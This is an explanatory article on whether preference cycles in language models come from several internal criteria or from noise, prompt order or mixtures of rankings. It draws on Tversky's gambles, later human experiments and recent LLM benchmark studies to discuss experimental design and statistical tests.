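# Testing whether a model's preference cycles come from several internal criteria

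## Preference cycles and their possible causes

A preference cycle is a pattern of choices in which the chooser prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Psychologists and economists have looked for these cycles in people since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have found them in language models, which can pick one of two options when asked.

A single scale from worse to better can't represent a preference cycle, so it can't fully summarize the values of a model that has one. A cycle could also be a sign that the network holds several criteria that rank the same options differently. But chance or the order in which the options appeared can also produce cycles, and a record of the model's choices is a poor guide to some of the most important differences between these causes.

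*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) defines a chooser as preferring X to Y if it picks X in more than half of the choices between the two. Tversky used this definition because people often give different answers when they face the same pair repeatedly. Language models also do this when they draw each answer at random from a range of likely ones. Saying that a model "prefers" X in this sense does not imply that it wants or feels anything.

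Preferences are transitive if, whenever the chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. A triple is a set of three options that the experimenter offers two at a time. It is the smallest set on which transitivity can fail.

An attribute is a property of an option that the experimenter can vary, such as its speed or its safety. A criterion is something inside the model that favours options for one attribute, and that a researcher could change without changing the other criteria. An evaluator is a part of the model that ranks options by itself and keeps its ranking when a researcher removes the other evaluators. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the fact that a model could have two criteria without having two evaluators.

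### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses between three plans with scores for speed and safety. Plan X has speed 9 and safety 2, plan Y has speed 7 and safety 4, and plan Z has speed 5 and safety 6. If two plans differ in safety by 3 or more, the model picks the safer one. Otherwise it picks the faster one.

| Pair | Difference in safety | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 | speed (9 against 7) | X |
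| Y and Z | 2 | speed (7 against 5) | Y |
| X and Z | 4 | safety (2 against 6) | Z |

The model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. X is slightly less safe than Y, and Y is slightly less safe than Z. Each of these differences is too small to affect the choice, but the combined difference between X and Z is large enough that the model prefers Z.

Tversky imagined an employer who cares far more about applicants' intelligence than about their experience, but who knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. When two scores differ by less than about 3 points, the employer therefore ignores the difference and chooses the more experienced applicant. Each decision is easy to defend, but the employer's preferences can still form a cycle. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

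If the model had added its criteria into one score per plan, its preferences could not have cycled, because if X's score is higher than Y's and Y's is higher than Z's, then X's is higher than Z's. As Tversky pointed out, the same argument applies to any method that gives each option its own number and picks the option with the higher number, even if the method doesn't use addition. A weighted sum is limited further with these three plans because Y lies exactly halfway between X and Z on both attributes. Whatever positive weights the model gives to speed and safety, it must rank the plans X, Y, Z or Z, Y, X, or be indifferent among all three.

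### Five candidate causes

Now suppose an experimenter does not know the rule and can observe only the cycle. The cycle could have at least five different causes.

The least interesting cause is random variation around one ranking. Suppose the model ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and follows that ranking 70% of the time on every pair. If the experimenter asks about each pair once, the three answers will form a cycle 21% of the time, 14.7% in one direction (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) and 6.3% in the other. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A cycle in single answers is therefore weak evidence of a cyclic preference. This is another reason to define preference over many repetitions, because a cycle caused by random variation disappears with enough of them.

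Repeating the trials does not remove a prompt artefact, which is a choice pattern caused by the options' order, labels or wording rather than their content. If a model tends to choose the plan listed first, and the experimenter always lists X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, the model's choices will form a cycle even if it never compares speed or safety. Order effects have a known source in the model's architecture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a language model processes the two options asymmetrically because it tracks their positions and reads later text in the light of earlier text, but not the reverse. In models trained to judge pairs of answers, shuffling the order during training reduces the problem, but the output remains highly asymmetric.

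A more serious alternative explanation is that the model has a single evaluator whose weights depend on the pair being compared. Suppose it computes one weighted sum for each pair, in which a point of speed always counts 1, while a point of safety counts 0.5 when the safety gap is small and 2 when it is large. Between X and Y, X gains 2 for speed and loses 1 for safety, so the model picks X. It picks Y over Z by the same calculation. Between X and Z, X gains 4 for speed and loses 8 for safety, so the model picks Z. These choices match the table, but they come from a single calculation, no part of which produces its own ranking.

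Then there is the hypothesis that gives the subject its interest, in which several criteria compare the options attribute by attribute within a decision. Tversky contrasted two ways of choosing between options with several attributes. A chooser can work out a total for each option and then compare the totals, or it can compare the options on each attribute and then combine the results of those comparisons. He wrote the second method as a formula, the additive difference model. With two attributes, the chooser prefers X to Y when

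f(X's lead in speed) + g(X's lead in safety) > 0,

where a lead is negative if X is behind, and where f and g turn the size of a lead into an advantage or a disadvantage. The two-step rule is an extreme case, in which g stays at zero until the gap reaches the threshold. No threshold is necessary, though. Let f leave the lead as it is, and let g cube it and divide by 6. X then beats Y by 2 − 8/6, or about 0.7, and Y beats Z by the same amount, but X against Z comes to 4 − 64/6, or about −6.7, so Z wins. The cycle is back, although the model has used both attributes in every choice.

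Tversky proved that preferences under this model are transitive only under strict conditions. With two attributes, f and g must be the same function up to a change of unit. With three or more, every function must be linear. If a network does compare options attribute by attribute, perfect transitivity would therefore be something of a coincidence. Tversky warned, however, that the cycles may be very difficult to find without knowing the shape of the functions.

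The last candidate is a mixture of orderings. Here each choice follows one of several consistent rankings, drawn afresh each time, and the cycle appears only when the experimenter pools the choices. Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann, in *Stable marriage with general preferences*, recount a study whose materials show how this works. Sixty-two college students chose between potential marriage partners:

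- x was very intelligent, plain and well off
- y was intelligent, very good looking and poor
- z was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich

The three options rank x, y, z by intelligence; y, z, x by looks; and z, x, y by wealth. Someone who picked one of these rankings at random for every choice would take x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two times in three. These pooled preferences form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive.

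Seventeen of the students gave that cycle, when about eight would be expected to if they had all chosen by coin toss. Their answers alone are not enough to tell how they chose. A student who compares attribute by attribute within a decision, choosing whichever option is better on most of the three criteria, would produce this cycle. A student who follows a mixture, picking one criterion at random for each pair, would produce the same cycle if the criteria happened to come up in the right order.

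A mixture needs at least three rankings to produce a cycle in the majority sense. With only two, the majority preference matches the more frequent ranking on every pair where they disagree. In the running example, speed ranks the plans X, Y, Z and safety ranks them Z, Y, X, so switching at random between those two rankings could not produce the cycle.

Mixtures of transitive rankings are still a strong competing explanation. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the apparent violations were consistent with such mixtures. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) favours the same kind of explanation for language models.

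These causes can act together. In the same experiment, a model could compare options attribute by attribute, lean towards the first option and answer somewhat at random.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) proposed a theoretical framework that predicted cycles wherever preferences rest on numerous criteria. He argued that utility theory, which assigns each option a value on one scale, could not even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations.

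For AI systems, a more recent source is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first set out in an AI Alignment Forum essay about human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, formed by rewarding events. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a drive towards friendship that becomes active in situations like those that formed it.

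The overview *Shard Theory* extends the claim to reinforcement-learning agents in general, which are systems that learn through rewards that strengthen the behavior that led to them. On this view, training leaves an agent with several drives, each with its own triggers, rather than a single goal. The claim could apply to many language models, because they go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text.

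Explaining preference cycles with shard theory takes a further step. A model could have a drive for speed that is active in most comparisons of plans, and a drive for safety that becomes active only when one plan is much more dangerous than the other. Together, these would produce the two-step rule of the running example. But a single evaluator whose weights depend on the pair being compared could also give safety more influence as the gap in danger grows. Shard theory gives a reason to look for several evaluators in a trained network, but it would be a mistake to count a cycle as evidence that they are there.

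### Why choices alone cannot settle the cause

Better behavioural experiments can identify some of the possible causes. More repetitions reveal random variation, and swapping the order of the options reveals an order effect. The remaining causes are harder to tell apart from behaviour, because any pattern of preferences over pairs can be written as one function of the pair. A table that lists how often the model picks each option from each pair is trivially such a function.

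The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues gives each option its own list of numbers, and one fixed rule turns any two lists into a score for the first option over the second. The rule is antisymmetric, so swapping the options flips the sign of the score. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with long enough lists, the model can exactly reproduce any antisymmetric table of pairwise scores, including tables that contain cycles.

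Two numbers per option are enough to produce a single cycle. Options X, Y and Z can be drawn as arrows of length 1 from a common centre, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. In two dimensions, the score of one option over another is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. This score is about 0.87 for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The model converts scores into probabilities with a standard S-shaped curve, which turns 0.87 into a preference of about 70%. One evaluator can therefore produce a stable cycle, and neither of its two numbers needs to represent speed or safety.

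*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction and starts from the observation that no single scale of value can produce a cycle. Economists had a related construction much earlier. *The Nontransitive Consumer* (Shafer, 1974) showed that one continuous numerical function can represent a whole class of nontransitive preferences, and that a consistent theory of demand is possible without transitivity.

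A model with no preference cycles might also contain several criteria. If the functions f and g in Tversky's formula are linear, comparing options attribute by attribute leads to exactly the same choices as scoring each option separately. Good statistical fit does little to settle the question, because a description with several components may predict a model's choices better than a description with one even if nothing in the network corresponds to those components. Chawla and colleagues therefore claim only that models choose *as if* from several orderings.

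### What an intervention adds

Researchers can get around this problem by changing something inside the network and seeing which choices change with it. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes new lists from the earlier ones, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Ablation means removing a feature or a component from this calculation, for example by setting its activations to zero, and letting the rest run as usual. Steering means leaving the components in place but shifting the activations, while the model runs, along a direction that represents some quantity, such as how much a plan's safety matters.

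In the running example, ablating only the safety criterion leaves the model to choose by speed alone. It still picks X over Y and Y over Z, but it now also picks X over Z, so the cycle becomes the ranking X, Y, Z. Ablating the speed criterion instead doesn't change the choice of Z over X, because safety decided that pair. The effect on the other two pairs depends on how the safety criterion works. If it only responds to gaps of 3 or more, it doesn't affect pairs with a gap of 2, and the model should split its choices on them about evenly. If it is an evaluator, it ranks the plans Z, Y, X on its own.

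A single evaluator can produce even this result. If the ablation deletes the network's information about how safe each plan is, an evaluator that used to weigh both speed and safety will rank by speed alone, which looks like removing a separate safety evaluator. The ablation therefore has to disable the part that does the ranking and leave the information it uses intact. One check is to ask the model afterwards which plan is safer. If it still answers correctly but safety no longer affects its choices, the loss of information is a much less likely explanation.

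## Building triples with planned trade-offs

A researcher needs a cycle before testing whether removing a criterion makes it disappear. Searching a model's past choices for one is a poor way to start, because an unpredicted cycle could have any of the causes in the previous section. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes how researchers studying people start from a theory that allows cycles and choose X, Y and Z so that the theory implies one.

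### From two attributes to a predicted cycle

The experimenter first chooses the attributes, and needs the model to judge the options by only those attributes. Tversky pointed out that one person may think of a gamble in terms of odds and stakes, while another thinks of its average return and how widely the returns vary. A prediction based on odds and stakes would fail for the second person. He therefore described and displayed every option in the same few terms. In the running example, the experimenter would give the model only a speed score and a safety score for each plan.

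Next, the experimenter varies one attribute at a time. If two plans are equally fast and the model doesn't reliably pick the safer one, it may have misread the scores or have no preference for safer plans. Either way, it is too early to build a triple on safety. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran this check on sets of written descriptions at seven strengths. They had a judge model compare all 21 pairs in both orders and discarded any set on which the judge agreed with the intended ranking less than 95% of the time.

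The next step is to find the threshold, the smallest difference that decides a choice by itself. The experimenter can give one plan a lead of 2 in speed and widen its deficit in safety one point at a time. A model that follows the rule of the running example switches to the safer plan when the gap reaches 3. But a model that adds up weighted scores also switches at some point, so the experimenter should repeat the series with a lead of 4 in speed to avoid mistaking an ordinary exchange rate for a threshold. Under the threshold rule, the switch still comes at 3. If the model adds up scores and counts a point of safety as half a point of speed, the safer plan starts to win when the gap passes 4 in the first series and 8 in the second. With the cubed function from the previous section, the switch moves less, from about 2.3 to about 2.9.

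Thresholds differ between choosers. Tversky remarked that the difference between an IQ of 123 and one of 127 may matter to some people and be negligible to others. He identified two ways to deal with this and used both. An experimenter can space the options to fit each person's threshold, or use one set of options and select the people it suits. His second experiment began with ten profiles of college applicants in which intellectual ability rose from 63 to 90 in steps of 3, while emotional stability fell in steps of 6 and social facility in steps of 10. Pairs of these profiles differ in ability by 3 to 27 points, the kind of range needed to estimate a threshold.

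After estimating the threshold, the experimenter spaces the options so that neighbours differ by less than the threshold and the extremes differ by at least that much. Three evenly spaced options leave little room for error. If the step is 2, they cycle only when the threshold is above 2 and at most 4. Five options with the same step produce at least one cycle for any threshold above 2 and up to 8, so a longer chain can make up for a rough estimate. Of the ten triples in the five-option chain, three cycle if the threshold is between one and two steps, five if it is between two and three, and three if it is between three and four.

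Finally, the experimenter writes down the predicted direction before collecting any data. Random choices would produce the predicted cycle 12.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a cycle in either direction. A chain of five options is a much harder test because its ten pairs allow 1,024 patterns of choice, and a rule with a known threshold predicts exactly one of them.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's best-known options are five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise no payment.

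| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Preferences among these gambles cycle under a lexicographic semiorder that compares the chances of winning first and uses the prizes only when the chances are close. The chances differ by 1/24, or about 4 percentage points, between neighbouring gambles, and by about 17 points between a and e. Someone who ignores differences below 10 points will choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e for the larger prize, but e over a for the better chance. Tversky showed the prizes as numbers and the chances as sectors of a disc, expecting that at least some people would then overlook small differences in chance.

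He began with 18 Harvard undergraduates, who saw each neighbouring pair and the pair a and e three times. He kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and the better chance between a and e. They came back for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

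Six of the eight students had intransitive majority preferences, always in the predicted direction. The violations were statistically significant for five of them on Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Another student explained afterwards that he went by payoff when the difference between the gambles was small and by probability when it was big. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

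The preselection affects estimates of how common cycles are. Tversky reported 18 students in the first round, though Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, give the number as 22. If none of the ten students he turned away would have cycled, the five significant cases make up 28% of the original 18. Tversky argued that selection has no bearing on whether a given person's preferences are transitive, and he was right to the extent that the main data were new. An experimenter who screens dozens of language models or prompts and keeps the ones that cycle can make the same argument, provided that the cycles reappear in fresh trials and the report includes the number of discarded candidates.

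Tversky also tested the spacing directly. He gave 36 other students the original gambles and two altered sets, and counted how many students met the condition he had used for preselection. Thirteen met it on the original set, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, as one would expect if differences of 8 percentage points are harder to ignore than differences of 4.

In the other altered set, the chances stayed the same and the prizes fell in steps of 10 cents instead of 25. Eight students met the condition, down from 13. A strict lexicographic semiorder doesn't predict this drop, because the larger prize should win however small its advantage. The additive difference model can explain it, because a smaller advantage in prize is easier to outweigh. The drop could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a cycle comes from a threshold rule just because the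 gambles were designed with one.

Later experiments found fewer cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered the same gambles to hundreds of people, and very few gave the same cyclic pattern twice. But in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a simplified additive difference model to each person's choices in six replications of Tversky's task. The model fit most people very well, and many of them violated transitivity in predictable ways. However, fitting a model to choices already made is weaker evidence than successfully predicting new ones, and a single set of gambles offers little opportunity for such predictions.

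### Linked sets of options

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) used three sets of five gambles in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*. Each gamble had three attributes: a higher prize, a lower prize and the probability of winning the higher one. Within each set, one attribute stayed the same and the other two changed in steps of $4 or 4 percentage points.

| Set | Lower prize | Chance of the higher prize | Higher prize |
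|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | $24 down to $8 | 50% | $84 up to $100 |
| Equal higher prize | $24 down to $8 | 50% up to 66% | $100 |
| Equal lower prize | $0 | 50% up to 66% | $100 down to $84 |

The sets are linked because they reuse the same values. Suppose someone compares lower prizes first, then chances, then higher prizes, with a threshold for each of the first two. If this person cycles on the gambles with equal chances, the threshold for the lower prize must be above $4 and at most $16. If the same person always takes the better chance when the lower prizes are equal, the threshold for chances must be at most 4 points.

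These two results determine the person's choices among the gambles with an equal higher prize. Between neighbouring gambles, the $4 difference in lower prize is too small to matter, so the person prefers the one with the better chance. Between the extremes, the lower prizes differ by $16, and the person prefers the one with the worse chance. The person's preferences must therefore cycle here too, in a direction the experimenter knows in advance. A rule invented to explain one odd set of answers would be unlikely to pass this test.

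Across three experiments, 136 students chose between these gambles, each pair many times and in both orders. Each student had three sets, which gave 408 cases. In 333 of them, the student's most common pattern was the same in both orders. Only seven of these 333 patterns were cyclic, and they came from six students.

One of the six students gave exactly the same cyclic pattern in 20 of 30 presentations of the gambles with an equal higher prize, which would require a threshold above $4 for the lower prize. But the student's usual choices on the gambles with equal chances required a threshold of $4 or less. Linking the sets revealed this conflict, whereas an experiment with only one set would have counted the student as following the threshold rule.

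Only one of the 136 students cycled in two sets in a way that a single rule could explain. Birnbaum and Bahra then tested that student and the other 84 in the second and third experiments on a property they call interactive independence. If two options have the same value on one attribute, changing that shared value should not change the choice between them. Every lexicographic semiorder has this property, whatever its thresholds and whichever attribute comes first, because an attribute on which the options are equal cannot decide the choice.

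In one of these tests, the first gamble paid $95 or $5, and the second paid $55 or $20. When each gave a 95% chance of its higher prize, the first was worth $90.50 on average and the second $53.25. When each gave a 10% chance, the averages were $14 and $23.50. Someone following a lexicographic semiorder must make the same choice both times. The student with the linked cycles switched from the first gamble to the second in 43 of 44 tests of this kind. Of the 85 students, 79 made this switch more often than the opposite one.

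This systematic switching rules out threshold rules, and it also counts against any account in which fixed criteria each compare the options on one attribute and the results are added up. In Tversky's additive difference model, an attribute on which the options are equal adds nothing to the total, so changing its shared value cannot change the choice. The result also suggests that gambles are poorly suited to finding separate criteria, because how much a prize is worth depends on the chance of winning it, and anyone who works out an average return multiplies the two. Speed and safety need not combine in this way. An experimenter can check by giving both plans the same cost, changing that cost, and seeing whether the choice between them changes.

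Birnbaum (2010) had already run three tests of the whole family of lexicographic semiorders and found few people whose choices fitted any version. So this rule, which inspired the most famous cycles, probably doesn't describe how people choose between gambles. The method of linking sets is still useful, because it works for any theory with parameters that should stay the same from one set of options to another.

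### Triples with three attributes

A cycle can also be built without a threshold by scoring the options on three attributes and rotating the scores, so that each option beats one rival on two of the three attributes.

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on speed and economy, Y beats Z on speed and safety, and Z beats X on safety and economy. A model that picks the plan that wins on most attributes will cycle. A model that adds up the scores with equal weights will be indifferent, since every plan totals 6. Unequal weights will produce an ordinary ranking. The marriage partners in the previous section have the same structure and the same weakness, because a model that follows one randomly chosen attribute on each occasion will also cycle. Such a model won't cycle on the two-attribute triple, so it makes sense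 to use both designs.

The direction of the cycle also shows how much large differences count relative to small ones. X leads Y by one point on each of two attributes and trails by two points on the third. If a two-point difference counts for less than twice as much as a one-point difference, X wins and the cycle runs X, Y, Z. If it counts for more than twice as much, Y wins and the cycle runs backwards. A researcher who predicts only "a cycle" cannot tell these cases apart.

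Exactly this uncertainty arose in the experiment by Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. They built lotteries from a mathematical curiosity that resembles the rotated triple. In their most productive triple, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3
- Y pays £10 whatever happens
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5

If the lotteries are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle.

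Butler and Pogrebna avoided triples with nearly equal average returns, where a little noise could change a choice. They used at most two different amounts per lottery to keep the comparisons easy. They also displayed all three prizes separately, even identical ones, because earlier experiments had found that merging equal prizes in one option but not the other could produce choices that looked intransitive.

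One hundred students chose between the lotteries in each pair twice. On this triple, about 59% of the sets of three answers were cyclic, but most students preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the reverse of the cycle that the likelier-winner rule predicts. Across ten triples, about 26% of the answer sets were cyclic, with 19 percentage points in the reverse direction and only 7 in the predicted one. Butler and Pogrebna had said beforehand that two tendencies might pull in opposite directions, so they hypothesized only that cycles would occur in more than 5% of cases. That hypothesis held, but the theory behind the options didn't account for most of the cycles.

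Birnbaum reanalyzed Butler and Pogrebna's 11 triples, allowing for errors in the answers, and found significant cycles in four. He then gave 22 people the same kind of lotteries, presenting each choice 60 times, and found significant evidence that seven had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. People seem to cycle considerably more often on well-chosen options than they did on the linked gambles.

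### Control triples

A planned cycle is more convincing if small changes to the options make it disappear or reverse as predicted. The running example needs four such variants. The table lists each plan's speed score first and its safety score second, and the last column gives the threshold rule's prediction.

| Triple | X | Y | Z | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned cycle | 9, 2 | 7, 4 | 5, 6 | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X |
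| Spacing too small | 9, 2 | 7, 3 | 5, 4 | ranking X, Y, Z |
| Spacing too large | 9, 2 | 7, 5 | 5, 8 | ranking Z, Y, X |
| Reversed trade-off | 5, 6 | 7, 4 | 9, 2 | Y over X, Z over Y, X over Z |
| Better on everything | 9, 6 | 7, 4 | 5, 2 | ranking X, Y, Z |

When the spacing is too small, even the extremes differ by less than 3 in safety, so speed decides every pair, and when it is too large, safety does. A model that cycles on both of these triples is not using the threshold the experimenter assumed. The reversed trade-off keeps the labels but swaps the scores of X and Z. This should reverse a cycle that comes from the scores and leave unchanged one that comes from a preference for certain labels.

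The last triple contains no trade-off, because X is better than Y on both attributes and Y is better than Z on both. The weighted sum, the threshold rule and the additive difference model cannot produce a cycle here. Any cycles on this triple therefore give a rough estimate of how often the tested model cycles because of errors or other causes unrelated to competing criteria.

Butler and Pogrebna included comparisons of this kind. One triple imitated the lotteries of older experiments, and only about 6% of the answers on it were cyclic. They also altered the triple that had produced the most cycles, changing which of X and Z had the lower minimum prize and raising Z's top prize from £27 to £30 to keep its average return higher. The number of cyclic answer sets fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. Random error does not easily explain why one detail mattered so much, since it should have affected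 both triples in much the same way.

The controls can establish that the trade-off produces the cycle, which has to be settled first. They cannot distinguish the threshold rule from an evaluator whose weights depend on the pair, like the one in the previous section, because both lead to the same five predictions.

### Tversky's gambles in language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten of Meta's Llama models from 2023 and 2024 on gambles from this tradition. Five were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other five were trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions. The gambles came in five sets of five, three from Tversky and two from an experiment that Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober ran on people.

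The last two sets, which serve as a control, have the same chances of winning as Tversky's original gambles. The average return rises along the chain from $7.42 to $9.33 in one set and falls from $9.33 to $7.42 in the other, so a model that chooses by average return should rank the gambles in opposite orders in the two sets.

Song and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. They wrote the chance as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars". Each trial was independent, and the model had to answer with a single token, so it couldn't reason first.

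They then compared the choices with two accounts of transitivity. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, counts an option as preferred if it is chosen more than half the time, and requires those preferences to be transitive. The second is that the choices come from a mixture of orderings. They compared each account's predictions with those of a model that allows any set of choice rates, and counted a violation when this unrestricted model predicted the choices about three times better.

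Of 600 such comparisons, 11 were violations, or just under 2%. Ten violated the mixture account, and one violated weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models with the further training, and seven came from one model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs. A gamble's content is the same in every format, so at least some of these violations probably have more to do with wording than with values.

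Language models may cycle more often than these results suggest, because the gambles kept the spacing that their designers had chosen for people. A threshold rule produces a cycle on Tversky's original set only if the threshold is between about 4 and 17 percentage points, so a model with a threshold outside that range would look transitive. A model that always picked the first gamble would also look transitive. Once the two presentation orders are pooled, it would choose each option exactly half the time, which is consistent with both accounts of transitivity.

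Song and colleagues also print Tversky's second set with different values for the last two chances, 10/24 and 11/24 instead of 14/24 and 16/24. If the models saw the printed values, the third gamble was better than the fourth and fifth on both attributes, and much of the intended trade-off was missing.

### Cycles along a single attribute

Ajayi and colleagues looked for cycles differently, by improving one option and checking whether the model then liked it less. They took short statements about outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had claimed that language models have coherent values that emerge with scale. For each statement, Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions by changing a single property, which produced a value ladder with seven tiers. Human reviewers flagged ladders for revision and a judge model checked them all, leaving 100 ladders.

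*Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, gives an example. The original statement, in the fourth tier, is that a human is happy for ten minutes. In the first tier the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and in the seventh they feel happiness more intense than anything they have ever felt.

When the models compared two tiers of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model that values happiness should choose the ladder option at least as often when the happiness is stronger. Averaged over 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the combinations of a ladder and an alternative. For example, when one configuration of GLM-4.5 chose between a human's happiness and saving an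 alligator from death, it chose the happiness less often when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the sixth tier to the seventh.

The remaining 40.5% of combinations fail the test, which means the win rate drops at some step, even if only by one answer in 20. A majority cycle requires the win rate to fall from above one half to below it, so 40.5% is not the rate of preference cycles. For example, if the fourth tier beats the alternative 80% of the time and the fifth beats it 70% of the time, the combination fails, but the model still prefers both tiers to the alternative.

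The test can also wrongly pass a model that always chooses the alternative, because its win rate is perfectly flat. And if the order of the options sways the model on one tier but not on the tier below, the win rate can drop from 100% to 50% even when the model's values are consistent. A rising curve still fits the win rates well on average, and 77.2% of the combinations show a statistically reliable upward trend.

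Letting the models reason before answering raised the score of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of three related models, from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Some of the failures may nevertheless be real cycles, in which the model prefers strong happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to strong happiness. Such cycles would not support the usual accounts based on several criteria, because those accounts rule them out. Each criterion either ignores happiness or favours more of it, so in the additive difference model, moving from mild to strong happiness can only help the happiness option against the alligator. Under a threshold rule, too, more happiness can never turn a win into a loss. A mixture of orderings doesn't explain the cycles either, since every ranking that puts strong happiness above mild happiness and mild happiness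 above the alligator also puts strong happiness above the alligator.

Several criteria could still cause the cycles if the ladder changed a second attribute by accident. The top tier of the happiness ladder mentions involuntary laughter and tears, which a criterion for calm or self-control might count against it. The original statement in the fourth tier is also much shorter than its neighbours, and the choices could depend on length. Ajayi and colleagues had the judge model look for such problems, but at that stage they dropped a ladder only if at least four of its six steps looked strongly suspect. The cycles could also come from a single evaluator whose weights change with the pair, from order effects, or from noise.

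One-attribute ladders are therefore most useful as a control when testing the several-criteria hypothesis. An experimenter who builds speed and safety triples can take the same plans, vary only their safety, and compare each version with a fixed alternative. If cycles are as common on these ladders as on the planned triples, the trade-off between speed and safety probably doesn't cause the cycles.

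## Separating a cycle from noise and prompt effects

With a planned triple, the experimenter knows which cycle to look for. Before attributing that cycle to competing criteria, they must rule out noise, a mixture of orderings and effects of the prompt's layout. All of these checks start from how often the model picks each option.

### Measuring choice rates

The simplest method is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. Chawla and colleagues did this at each model's default temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Counting measures what a user would see, including the effect of any reasoning the model writes first. But with 20 answers and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and a triple needs three such measurements. Chawla and colleagues also discarded answers that named neither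 option, so a model's refusals don't show up in its rates.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read the rates directly from next-word probabilities. They told five models to answer only with the number 1 or 2, and compared the probabilities of those two tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which together averaged at least 98% of the total for each model. This removes sampling error, because the same prompt always gives the same probabilities. But it only measures what the model would answer straight away, and a model that elaborates first may reach a different conclusion. The method also can't be used on models such as Claude, whose token probabilities are not available.

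Temperature affects the rates too. At a temperature of 1, the answers follow the model's probabilities, and lowering the temperature makes the likelier answer even more likely. Suppose a model that answers with one token picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X 60% of the time each at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, each rate rises to 69%. The preferences keep their direction, but the sum of the three rates rises from 1.8 to 2.08. The next part explains why a sum above 2 matters.

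### Three rules for choice rates

Weak stochastic transitivity requires majority preferences to be transitive, so every majority cycle violates it. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. The triangle inequality requires the rates of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X to sum to between 1 and 2.

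| X over Y | Y over Z | Z over X | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% | holds | fails | 1.9 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | fails | fails | 1.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | holds | fails | 2.1 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | fails | fails | 2.4 |

In the first row, X beats Z 70% of the time, less than the 80% that strong transitivity requires. The model still ranks the options X, Y, Z, so violating strong transitivity does not by itself show a cycle. X and Z may just be hard to compare, for example because they differ on more attributes.

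The limits of the triangle inequality come from counting how many of the statements "X is above Y", "Y is above Z" and "Z is above X" can be true of one ordering. At most two can be true, because all three would form a cycle. At least one must be true, because otherwise the ordering would contain the reverse cycle. If each choice follows an ordering drawn from a fixed mixture, the rates at which the model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X add up to an average of ones and twos. A sum above 2 therefore rules out every fixed mixture, however many orderings it has. But if a wide gap in safety makes the model more likely to follow its safety ordering, the mixture changes from pair to pair and the limits no longer apply.

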